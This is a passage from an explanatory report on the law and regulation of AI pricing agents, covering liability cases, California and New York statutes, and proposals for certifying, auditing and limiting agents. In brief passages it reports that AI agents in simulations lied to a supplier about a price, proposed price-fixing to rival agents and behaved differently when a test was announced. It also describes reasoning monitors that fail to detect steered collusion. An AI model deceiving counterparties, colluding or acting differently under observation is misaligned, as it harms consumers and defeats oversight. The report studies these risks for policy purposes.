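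When the shares are equal, the sale fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher. If neither agent tends to estimate higher than the other, this happens about half the time. Both principals might have wanted the lost sale, since a product that costs $50 to make could have been sold for $80 at a profit.

The agents in this example disagree about the value, so proof that the seller's agent applied its rule correctly would not help, but evidence about the data behind the $120 estimate might. If the buyer's agent found the data convincing and both agents revised their estimates to $110, both rules would give a price of $88. The buyer would then pay $8 more than its original limit because of this evidence, so the evidence would need to be reliable.

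The failure also depends on rigid instructions. The agents in Project Deal haggled, and a seller's agent that was allowed to go below $96 could have settled at $80. But a buyer who expects the seller to lower the price has a reason to understate its estimate, and the shared rule then no longer guarantees either side a fair price.

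## Who is liable when an agent sets a price or makes a promise

When two agents reach a deal, one of the people they act for may want to get out of it, or may find that the other side's software promised something different. Courts have so far handled both problems with rules that existed long before the software.

### A chatbot's false promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares, and its chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay.

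In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated misleading information from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. To succeed in such a claim, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

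Comparing the chatbot to an employee would not have helped the airline either, because employers normally answer for what their staff tell customers. In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in guidance for businesses that, under consumer law, a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The decision also rests on negligence, and Air Canada hardly tried to show that it had been careful. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly would have a better defence. An agent that composes its own answers will sometimes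 give a wrong one despite good testing, and a customer who can sue only for negligence might then lose.

Negligence law also compensates people for their losses but does not enforce promises. If a shop's agent offers a tungsten cube for $1 and the shop refuses to deliver it, a customer who has not yet paid has lost nothing and would need a contract to get the cube.

### Ether at 250 times the market price

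Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main trader. B2C2, another trading firm, used software that calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, foresaw that there might be too few orders for this calculation, so he gave the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

In April 2017 a chain of events brought that price into use:

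1. Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which lost its feed of outside prices.
2. Orders on the exchange gradually thinned out.
3. The exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price.
4. The best available price was B2C2's fallback.

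The programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake. This doctrine can release a party who was mistaken about a basic term of a contract if the other side knew of the mistake, or in some cases should have known and behaved unconscionably. Programs made the trades, and nobody on either side knew about them at the time, so the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its decisions could be traced to what Boonen had written.

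The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. They also considered anything that he or anyone else running the software learned before the trades. If Boonen had noticed the fault during the night and left the software on to profit from it, B2C2 would probably have lost.

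The evidence favoured Boonen. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 in case something unexpected happened, and that he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The majority also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. The trades were therefore valid.

Jonathan Mance dissented, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. Boonen's email to Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown was some evidence of what such a trader would have thought. The majority replied, in effect, that traders who choose automatic trading give up the chance to review each deal, and that a court should not restore it afterwards.

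The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its prices in advance and the same prompt can produce different answers. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind should count in that case. Mance's test avoids the problem, since it does not require anyone to have known anything when the contract was made. But it would help only with glaring errors, such as a price 250 times the market rate, because a price 20% above the competitive level looks ordinary.

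Under the two cases, it is easier to hold a firm responsible for its software's statements than to prove what the firm knew. In a simulation, Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about what it was paying for soda, using a false figure that was not in its instructions. A real supplier could argue, as Moffatt did, that the business was responsible for the statement. But to prove fraud, the supplier would normally have to show that someone at the business knew the figure was false or did not care whether it was true.

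### California's AB 316: autonomy is no excuse

California's AB 316 (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to the company that builds an agent as well as the shop that runs it. The law would rule out Air Canada's argument as the tribunal understood it.

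The law creates no new ground for suing, so plaintiffs still need an existing one, such as the general duty of ordinary care described in the California Legislature's analysis *AB 316* (2025). Defendants keep their other defences, such as disputing that the AI caused the harm, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable or showing that someone else was partly at fault.

A shop owner is not allowed to argue that the agent acted by itself, but the foreseeability defence could let the owner make part of the same case by arguing that nobody could have expected an agent selling drinks to invent a supplier's quote. This argument would have been fairly good in 2024, but it is much weaker now that Andon Labs has published repeated examples of agents inventing such quotes.

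### California's AB 325: shared pricing software

AB 325 took effect on the same day and amends the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* defines a common pricing algorithm as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. Commercial terms include service levels and output, so the law could cover a tool that recommends how many apartments to leave empty. The law makes no exception for public data, as Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* notes, so prices on a rival's menu or roadside sign count as competitor data.

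Using or distributing such an algorithm is not illegal in itself. The first prohibition applies only if the use or distribution is part of a contract, trust or conspiracy to restrain trade. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Smith, describes this as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard.

The second, newer prohibition bars anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends. The plaintiff does not have to prove an agreement. The law does not define "coerce", but the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that legislative materials suggest the term includes penalising a business for declining a recommended price.

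The McDonald's engine uses other chains' menu prices and serves many separate owners, so it appears to meet the definition whether or not the owners compete with each other. A Californian franchisee who lost a renewal after rejecting the engine's recommendations would not need to prove a conspiracy among owners, which is the hardest part of Thomas's case in Chicago. But the franchisee would have to show that rejecting the recommendations caused the loss.

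AB 325 also changes what a plaintiff must set out at the start of a case. The complaint must show that an agreement is plausible, but it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action, according to the text quoted in the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). Plaintiffs can rarely examine a pricing program until a judge orders the defendant to hand over documents, so those whose cases survive this stage have a much better chance of finding evidence.

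The division, California's fuel-market watchdog, sent that letter to the petrol industry in November 2025. On 22 June 2026 drivers filed one of the first cases under the new law, according to PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026). They are suing the software supplier Kalibrate and companies including BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven and Walmart, which together operate more than 1,700 Californian stations. They allege that Kalibrate's program used shared confidential data and raised prices by up to 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel.

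The lawsuit also alleges that Kalibrate warned stations that undercutting rivals would start a "downward spiral", and that it offered a "restoration" tool that helped nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at about the same time (Rico, 2026, *Gas station owners have found a use case for AI, lawsuit says*). If the drivers can prove this, their evidence of coordination will be much more direct than the German researchers' price records. None of the defendants immediately responded to requests for comment, and no court has tested the allegations.

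The drivers may benefit less from the lower pleading standard than the legislature intended, because they sued in federal court, and federal courts normally apply their own pleading rules even to state-law claims.

### New York's disclosure law and rent law

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025, according to Singer, Chun and colleagues (2025) in *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*. It requires a business that advertises a price set by an algorithm using the customer's personal data to add the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data."

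The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that New York's Algorithmic Pricing Act violates the First Amendment by forcing shops to speak against their will. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that a federal court dismissed the case in October 2025. The federation appealed, and in February the privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting the law.

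Shoppers learn from the notice that their data affected the price, but not whether other people paid less. The notice is also not required for prices assigned at random, so Instacart's price tests would not have needed one if the company's account of them is right.

The state's other law bans software that recommends rents, lease renewal terms or ideal occupancy levels, according to Newsday. It amends New York's antitrust law and was the first such ban by a state, Multifamily Dive reports. It took effect on 15 December 2025, after RealPage had sued to block it. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), RealPage calls the law the "Rent Advice Statute" and argues that it makes giving or receiving advice illegal.

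A federal judge in Manhattan later suspended enforcement of New York's rent software law while the case continues, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on free speech grounds, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* reports that the order blocks only part of the law and that RealPage opposes the state's request for reconsideration.

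US courts are usually more willing to accept a compulsory factual notice than a ban on speech, so the two results are more consistent than they look. A recommendation tool gives a person advice, which may be protected speech, while a market agent that changes the price by itself advises nobody. The rent case could therefore make it easier for a state to restrict software that acts alone than software that leaves the decision to a landlord, which would be odd given that managers accepted most of RealPage's recommendations.

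### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume a defect.

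This would help when a well-tested agent still makes a mistake, one of the problems *Moffatt* left open. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If a restaurant's software kept chicken on sale for too long, a customer who fell ill might have a claim against the software's maker, but one who only paid too much for the chicken would not. The owner of a convenience store could not claim for unsold lunch boxes either.

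### One price rise and four possible defendants

Suppose a Californian sandwich chain requires its franchisees to use a pricing agent from an outside vendor. One franchisee competes with an independent shop across the road, which uses an agent from a different vendor. Costs and demand are the same as in the two-seller market, in dollars, so the competitive price of a sandwich is $5.33. Each agent can see and react to the other's posted prices. After a few months both shops charge $7, although nobody told the agents to cooperate and they exchanged no messages.

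The franchisee's agent quotes Ana $5.33 in the shop's ordering app, then raises the price while she is paying, and her card is charged $7. Ben sees $7 on the menu board and pays it. Both have paid $1.67 more than the competitive price, but their legal positions are very different.

Ana can sue the franchisee for breaking its promise or misleading her. She needs only the quote and the receipt, and AB 316 prevents the franchisee from arguing in its defense that the agent acted autonomously. She might also sue the franchisor, if it controlled the part of the business that caused the harm. The franchisee could try to recover the money from the vendor, but the two may have no contract.

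Ben has several possible defendants and no easy claim:

| Defendant | Ground | What Ben must prove | On these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franchisee and rival shop | Price-fixing | An agreement between them | Fails |
| Vendor | Distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy | Shared use, competitor data and an agreement | Fails for lack of an agreement |
| Franchisor | Coercing the franchisee to adopt the algorithm's price | Penalties or threats for refusing it | Possible |

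The vendor's program appears to be a common pricing algorithm, because all the chain's franchisees use it and it reads the rival's prices. But that is not enough to establish liability without an agreement. Ben's case would be much stronger if both shops had bought from the same vendor and given it confidential sales figures, as alleged in the federal case that RealPage settled.

His claim against the franchisor depends mainly on records. A contract clause that punishes overrides would be strong evidence of coercion, and so would a poor review for an owner who had charged $6. If franchisees could change any price without consequences, requiring them to install the agent would probably not be coercion.

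The franchisor could also argue that the agent set the price rather than recommending it. AB 325's definition covers algorithms that "set" prices, but its ban on coercion refers to a price "recommended by" the algorithm. On that reading, a franchisor would be liable for forcing owners to accept recommended prices but not for having the agent set prices without their say. A court may well reject such a perverse reading, but the legislature could have avoided the question by including "set" in the ban as well.

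The result might also change if one agent had emailed the other to propose a price of $7, as Claude models did in Andon Labs' simulations, and the other had accepted. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, each shop would struggle to disown messages its own software sent. The shops would reply that an illegal agreement requires a shared intention and that neither owner knew about the emails, which raises the same problem as *Quoine*. Ben would have a good argument that owners who authorise an agent to write to competitors should be responsible for what it agrees to. An owner who read the emails and left the agent running would have little defence.

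### High prices without an agreement

On the original facts, Ben probably has no claim if the franchisor did not coerce anyone. AB 316 would not help him because it removes a defense, and the shops don't need one to charge $7. AB 325 would not cover two independent shops that each used their own program, because each program would have only one user. New York's notice requirement would not apply either, since everyone pays the same price.

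Public authorities can do slightly more. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair methods of competition even when there is no agreement, and it is using this power against Amazon. EU law prohibits dominant firms, including firms that are dominant together, from charging unfair prices, but authorities rarely bring such cases. Neither power gives Ben a straightforward way to recover his $1.67.

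Supporters of a new rule can point out that the present one gives owners a reason not to check on their agents. If liability depends on what a person knew or intended, an owner who never reads the agent's notes is safer than one who does. They can also ask why autonomy should be no defence when an agent harms someone by accident, yet protect its owner when the agent keeps prices high by avoiding competition. Courts could also have better evidence than they get from human managers, because an expert can rerun an agent's decisions with altered plans, as Fish and colleagues did.

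The main objection is that a court would need to know the competitive price. Ben's loss is easy to calculate only because the example includes a demand formula. Even with Germany's detailed petrol price records, Assad and colleagues could estimate only an average effect, not how much of one station's price was due to software. A court would have far less data on a sandwich shop, and the shop's costs change. If beef became more expensive, two honest shops could raise their prices in the same week and be sued for it.

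A broad rule could also discourage software that helps buyers, such as the low-price setup that Bichler and colleagues tested. A franchisee who could be sued whenever prices looked high might go back to setting them by hand, or pay a vendor extra for legal protection. Aaron Roth's objection to Hartline's proposed ban applies here too, since a high price may only mean that the program was badly designed.

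These objections are strong against a law that makes the price itself illegal, but weaker against one aimed at owners or vendors who leave an agent running after discovering that it keeps prices up to avoid retaliation. Such a law could follow *Quoine*, where the court considered what people learned after they had written the program. An authority could then order the firm to change the agent without first calculating the exact competitive price.

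Such a law would have to cover what a firm should have known as well as what it did know, or it would give owners another reason not to check. That standard would put more responsibility on the vendor and the franchisor than on the franchisee. The franchisee sees one shop's prices and probably cannot inspect the program. The vendor can compare results across all its customers, and the franchisor could have asked for those results before making the agent compulsory.

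## Proposals for testing, monitoring and limiting market agents

Legal rules based on what a vendor or franchisor should have known about an agent can work only if someone can find out how the agent behaves. Researchers and authorities have proposed testing agents before firms use them, auditing their prices afterwards and setting rules for the places where agents interact. Firms can also limit their own agents.

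### Certification before deployment

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that an AI agent that reasons step by step should have to pass a behavioural test before it makes market decisions. Regulators would assume that a firm's agent colludes until the firm shows that the agent prices competitively.

Most of the evidence comes from a small open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Two copies of it set prices in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.92. Each run lasted 300 rounds and started near the competitive price.

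| Model | Instruction or change | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | The same, and the government is monitoring your behaviour | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | Maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | The same, with a description of how cartels work | 2.07 | 0.01 |
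| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit but avoid collusion | 1.47 | 0.00 |

Telling the small model to avoid collusion hurt both buyers and sellers, because prices rose so far that sellers' profits fell too. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction almost perfectly. The paper's claim that a bias towards collusion overrides a firm's instructions therefore holds for the small model but not for GPT-5.4, and a presumption against all reasoning agents looks too broad. The difference between the models is still a good reason to test agents, since a firm could not have predicted it from the prompt.

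Reading an agent's reasoning may be a poor substitute for testing the agent. The researchers derived a direction in the DeepSeek model's internal activity from decisions that raised or lowered later profits, then pushed the activity along that direction while the model reasoned. The average price ranged from 1.49 to 1.77, depending on the strength and direction of the push. Another copy of the model, given the reasoning to read, estimated the chance of collusion at 32–34% throughout. The ratings from a panel of seven judge models did not reliably track the change either.

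This intervention was artificial, so it doesn't prove that an ordinary agent's reasoning is useless as evidence. When the researchers told agents to collude, the judge's suspicion score rose from 3.4 to 6.4 out of 10. Fish and colleagues also changed prices by inserting sentences into agents' plans. An investigator should read an agent's reasoning, but should not clear a firm because that reasoning looks innocent.

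### What a certificate would test

The paper doesn't design a full certificate, but it sets four conditions for one:

1. The test markets stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers cannot train models to pass them.
2. The tester measures prices and profits, and requires sensible pricing near the competitive level as well as low collusive profit.
3. The agent plays against varied rivals, including copies of itself and programs known to collude or compete.
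4. The certificate covers a fixed prompt template, and lapses if the firm adds instructions or retrains the model.

The second condition matters because an agent charging 2.07, as in the fourth row of the table, would pass a test that measured only profit, even though its customers pay 40% more than the competitive price.

Simulated markets have a great advantage over court cases because the tester knows the competitive price. But an agent's behaviour depends on the market and its rivals, so it may not behave the same way in a real market. Calvano and colleagues' programs set far more competitive prices against new rivals, as did Bichler and colleagues' language models when they saw less of the market. The researchers who proposed certification reply that real markets have features that help coordination, such as stable rivals and predictable seasons. They also varied demand at random by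 up to 50% and found about as much collusion as before. This answers only part of the objection, because real markets also have changing costs, new entrants and thousands of products.

Testing an agent in a wider range of markets helps, but it requires many more trials. Combining five kinds of rival, four sets of available data and three cost levels gives 60 markets. With 20 runs of 300 rounds in each, the agent must make 360,000 pricing decisions, and the tester must start again whenever the firm changes the model. A certificate limited to one product and region would require fewer markets but would be of little use to a shop that sells other products.

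Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, doubt that such testing can establish much, because testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a pricing program might receive. They also cite Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently in emissions tests. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when a test was announced, which suggests that newer language models may also behave differently when tested. The certification paper proposes looking for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, because its written reasoning may not show them.

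A certification test would therefore be more useful for flagging problem agents than for approving agents. If an agent reaches near-monopoly prices against a copy of itself in a simple market, a regulator has a good reason to ask the firm for changes. Competitive pricing in the same test is much weaker evidence of how the agent will later price in a real market.

Certifying only one shop may not help buyers much either. When the researchers pushed only one of three sellers towards competition or collusion, they found no statistically clear effect on average prices.

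### Auditing a seller's regret

Hartline and his co-authors would instead check the prices an agent actually charged. Their test uses calibrated regret, another name for the swap regret discussed with the German petrol stations. For each price the seller charged, the auditor works out which other price would have earned the most in those rounds if rivals' prices had stayed the same. Calibrated regret is the average profit per round that the seller missed by not switching to those prices.

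In the two-seller market where each unit costs 2, the figures are:

| Both sellers charge | Best reply | Actual profit | Profit from best reply | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.33 | 5.33 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.50 | 24.0 | 24.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 5.75 | 25.0 | 28.1 | 3.1 |

A seller may have kept its price at 7 because it expected its rival to retaliate against a cut. The audit does not count this as a justification, because it holds the rival's prices fixed. It therefore detects tacit collusion without evidence of messages or intentions. It would also detect two sellers who followed the same adviser's recommendation of 7. The monitor in the RealPage settlement, by contrast, checks whether the company follows rules about its data and software.

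The test is weaker against moderate overcharging. When both sellers charge the same price, regret in this market equals

1.125 × (price − 5.33)²

so half the overcharge produces only a quarter of the regret. An auditor needs some tolerance, because even a good program makes mistakes while it learns. If the auditor allows regret of 1 per round, about 4% of profit, both sellers can charge 6.28 and pass. That is 18% above the competitive price and gives them 81% of the extra profit of a joint monopoly.

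Calibrated regret considers a separate replacement for each price so that good results from one price can't mask a poor choice of another. Hartline and colleagues describe a seller that can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, matching its rival. This compares very well with charging all customers any single price, so a weaker test that made only that comparison would pass it. Calibrated regret assesses the 0.66 price separately, which shows that charging those customers 0.60 would have earned more.

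A sequel, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), strengthens the case for the stricter test. It constructs a market in which one seller manipulates a common type of learning program into charging high prices. Both sellers gain, and both would pass the weaker test, even though neither has private information about buyers.

### The records behind an audit

An auditor can see how much a seller sold at a price of 7, but has to estimate how much it would have sold at 5.75. So for each round, the seller records its price, the quantity sold and the probability that its program would choose each possible price.

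Suppose a program charges 7 in 90% of rounds and 5.75 in the other 10%, chosen at random, while its rival stays at 7. Profit averages 28.1 in the rounds at 5.75, which is 3.1 more than in the rounds at 7. Because the rounds were chosen at random, 28.1 is a fair estimate of what 5.75 would have earned in the other rounds too, so regret is 0.9 × 3.1, or about 2.8. If the program had favoured 5.75 on busy days, this simple comparison would mislead, but the auditor could correct for that by using the recorded probabilities to give rare choices more weight.

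The original test required a program to have some chance of choosing every possible price. This usually reduces profit only slightly. A competitive seller that tried 7 in one round out of a hundred would lose about 0.25% of its profit. But shops have ordinary reasons to avoid certain prices, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The test in the sequel allows this, but assumes that each untried price would have earned as much as the evidence permits. In the example, the seller sold 7.5 units at 5.75, so an auditor who knows only that a higher price never sells more would have to allow for 7.5 sales at an untried 6.50. That implies a profit of 33.8, when the true profit at that price is 27. A seller can therefore fail the test because of prices it never tried.

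Few existing records would be enough for an audit. Germany's petrol price data lack sales figures for individual stations and do not show how the pricing programs choose. A language model that returns only one price does not provide the probability of each possible price either. Bichler and colleagues tested a cheaper set-up in which Gemini assigned a probability to each price, so it would produce this information automatically. Hartline and colleagues show that, for a program that changes slowly, an auditor can instead use the frequency of each price over a period.

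A more serious problem is that the auditor may not know the seller's cost. The auditor then has to assume whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller look best. If our seller's cost could be as high as 4.50, a price of 7 can be the best reply to a rival's price of 7, and regret falls to zero. If the auditor can establish that the cost is between 1.50 and 2.50, regret is at least 2. The 2025 paper finds the same problem with simulated Q-learning sellers, whose high prices failed the audit under a narrow cost range and passed under a very wide one. It concludes that a regulator would have to investigate which costs are reasonable, so the audit cannot be purely mechanical.

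A pass means that the seller's prices were close to its best reply for some plausible cost, given what can be inferred from the data about the information it had. The market price can still be high when a seller passes. In the lottery example by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the learning program would pass, so an authority would have to audit its rival too.

Failing the test does not prove collusion, as Aaron Roth's remark about "dumb" pricing shows. Hartline argues that it is still fair to require everyone to pass, because good programs already exist and other programs can keep the necessary records with little loss. This would create a new duty to price competently, which is easier to justify for a national vendor than for a corner shop.

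Other approaches require less data or intervene earlier. San Francisco has banned automated rent-setting, which also rules out software that would cut rents in a downturn. Chassang and Ortner propose a "pricing wrapper", a program that surrounds a pricing algorithm and keeps its regret low. An authority could also inspect source code, though a neural network's code reveals little about how it will set prices.

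### Rules where several firms' agents meet

An audit covers one seller at a time, but some failures arise from interactions between agents. Reid and colleagues sort these interactions into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The examples below apply their tiers to particular markets.

| Tier | Who makes the rules | Example | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all the agents | Claudius and its AI chief executive | That organisation |
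| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Sellers' agents on an online marketplace | Each firm for its own agent, the operator for the shared rules |
| Open environment | No central authority | A shopping assistant that buys from any website | Firms for their own agents, and standards bodies or authorities for parts of the rest |

At each step, a firm controls less of what can go wrong. Franchises are hard to classify. If the franchisees are independent, McDonald's pricing engine looks federated, but McDonald's wrote the rules and can refuse to renew the franchisees' contracts.

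Vending-Bench Arena shows how oversight duties might be divided between the agents' owners and the marketplace operator. When GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price for water, the owner of each rival agent could have barred their own agent from discussing prices with competitors. Only the operator could see every message and penalise the proposal. The simulated management never stepped in, so each agent had to decide how far to trust the others.

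A sensible division of responsibility would make each firm responsible for its agent's instructions, spending limits and the data it may reveal. The marketplace would verify whom each agent represents and keep a record of agents' messages. It would also control the timing of offers, because no single seller can stop buyers' assistants from taking the first offer they receive.

But the operator may not want low prices. If it takes 10% of sales in the two-seller market, it earns 3.56 per seller at the competitive price, 3.60 if both sellers charge 6, and 3.50 if both charge 7. It therefore has a small financial incentive to break up a cartel that charges 7, but none to stop sellers from charging 6. If it steers sellers towards 6, it also risks becoming the hub of an unlawful arrangement.

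Handing enforcement to another language model doesn't look promising yet. The certification paper added a "warden", another copy of the same small model, with the power to fine the sellers. The average price fell from 1.67 to 1.64 with two sellers and rose from 1.55 to 1.63 with three, but both changes could be due to chance.

Platforms that supply pricing tools could apply a stricter test than an outside auditor. Hartline and colleagues note that sellers on sites such as Airbnb and eBay may have to enter their costs when they set up a tool. The platform could then test whether the prices are competitive for those costs, instead of searching for a cost that would justify them. A seller could still enter a false cost, but would leave a record of it.

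Even then, no one is obviously responsible for some risks. If ten shops' ordering agents react to the same storm warning on the same morning, the wholesaler faces a false surge in demand even though each shop has governed its own agent. Reid and colleagues identify such gaps for policymakers but do not recommend policies.

### The French competition authority's opinion

The Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, has examined agents that stand between shops and their customers. Its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) draws on about 40 responses to a public consultation, interviews and a small experiment run by the authority.

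It is more concerned with who controls the agents than with the prices they set. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. A shopper who asks an agent for a product typically sees a handful of offers, while a search page would list ten or more, and neither the shopper nor the shops can tell how the agent chose them. The agent's developer could favour its own services or its partners'. An agent that reorders goods automatically may then repeat the first choice for years without checking whether a cheaper product has appeared.

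In the authority's experiment, the range of sources varied greatly by subject. OpenAI's agent cited 42 websites in answering 100 questions about transport, and 152 in answering 50 about hotels. Gemini cited more in both cases, and consulted the price-comparison site Idealo for 87% of its answers about purchases. A narrow set of sources means that a few sites influence many purchases, but it does not prove bias.

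These effects are still small. Agents send French online shops less than 5% of their traffic, though *AI agents*, the English summary of the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion, gives a possible range of 20–25% by 2030. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France when the opinion appeared.

The Autorité de la concurrence concludes that agents' scope is for now too limited for collusion, because they do not negotiate or truly represent the buyer. That is reasonable for shopping assistants in France in July 2026, but it does not extend to sellers' pricing software, which works without a negotiating partner and had apparently raised margins at German petrol stations years earlier. The opinion does warn that shops could end up coordinating if they rely on only a few agents. If sellers chose developers independently, in proportion to the three companies' market share, two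 neighbouring sellers would choose the same one at least 24% of the time.

The authority makes six recommendations:

1. Enforce existing rules fully, use guidelines before new laws, and make any new law at EU level.
2. Watch large technology companies' stakes in rival developers, users' real freedom to choose another agent, and the criteria by which agents rank offers.
3. Keep distribution channels open, including the cloud marketplaces that sell access to models.
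4. Help users to compare offers, and have public experts test agents.
5. Let users move their data to another agent without losing much.
6. Keep the technical standards for agents' purchases open, so that no dominant firm controls them.

The fifth recommendation, a right to switch agents, could help people with weak agents, such as the Project Deal participants who did not notice that their agents had got them worse prices. But this right is of limited use to people who don't know that another agent would have done better. They could learn this from the public testing in the fourth recommendation.

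None of the six would require firms to certify pricing agents or keep auditable records. The authority prefers to act quickly, and cites interim measures as proof that existing law allows this. The European Commission opened a case in December 2025 over Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and in June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore access. The FTC's case against Amazon has been far slower. But an authority can order access to WhatsApp without knowing any competitive price, whereas it would need to know that price to stop a petrol station from charging four cents too much.

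The opinion cites a more direct warning about collusion from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which said in March 2026 that advanced agents told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate without any firm intending it.

### Limits inside the firm

A firm can limit its own agents without waiting for any of this. A language-model agent consists of a model and surrounding software that turns the model's output into actions. Reid and colleagues note that this software can hold an action until a person approves it. A limit set in the software applies whatever the model writes, whereas the model may not follow a limit set in its prompt.

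**Price bounds** are the simplest limit, and they mainly protect the firm. A rule rejecting trades at more than twice the recent market price would have blocked all 13 sales of ether on Quoine's exchange at 250 times that price. A ceiling can also protect buyers, but it has to change with costs. In the two-seller market, a ceiling of 6 stops the agents from charging 7. If the cost per unit then rises from 2 to 4, the competitive price becomes 6.67, and the same ceiling reduces an honest seller's profit. A floor prevents sales below cost, but a floor above 5.33 would stop the agent from competing.

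**Caps on how fast agents can change prices** are harder to get right. Slower changes would give people time to notice a problem, and agents would take longer to settle on high prices. But evidence from online sales of allergy medicines suggests that one firm should not slow down alone, because it would have less reason to offer discounts. A cap that delays price increases but not price cuts would avoid much of that problem.

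**Approval above a threshold** takes less work than approving everything. A manager who spends 30 seconds on each of 400 daily recommendations needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. If only the 20 largest changes need approval, she needs 10 minutes. The agent can get round a 5% threshold unintentionally, because six increases of just under 5% are enough to raise a price from 5.33 to 7. The firm should therefore also compare each price with the price a month or two earlier.

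**Decision logs** cost little to store. A useful log records the data the agent saw, its instructions, the exact model version, the price, and any override with the name of the person who made it, so that an expert can rerun the decision. The agent's written reasoning belongs there too, but it is the least dependable part. The log can be used as evidence against the firm, which may concern its lawyers, but a firm that prices independently may one day need the same evidence in its defence.

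All these limits depend on people reviewing what the agent does. RealPage's customers reportedly accepted 80–90% of its recommendations, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they were careless, since a careful manager would accept about nine in ten if nine in ten were sound. A firm can test how carefully a manager reviews recommendations by adding a few deliberately bad ones to the queue, blocking them from taking effect, and counting how many the manager rejects.

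Reviewers seem to do better when their own mistakes hurt them. Many McDonald's franchisees refused a value menu that threatened their margins, despite pressure from headquarters. By the same logic, review inside a firm is weak protection for customers. Managers have a strong incentive to reject prices that drive customers away, but little reason to question a price that is profitable because a nearby rival has stopped competing.

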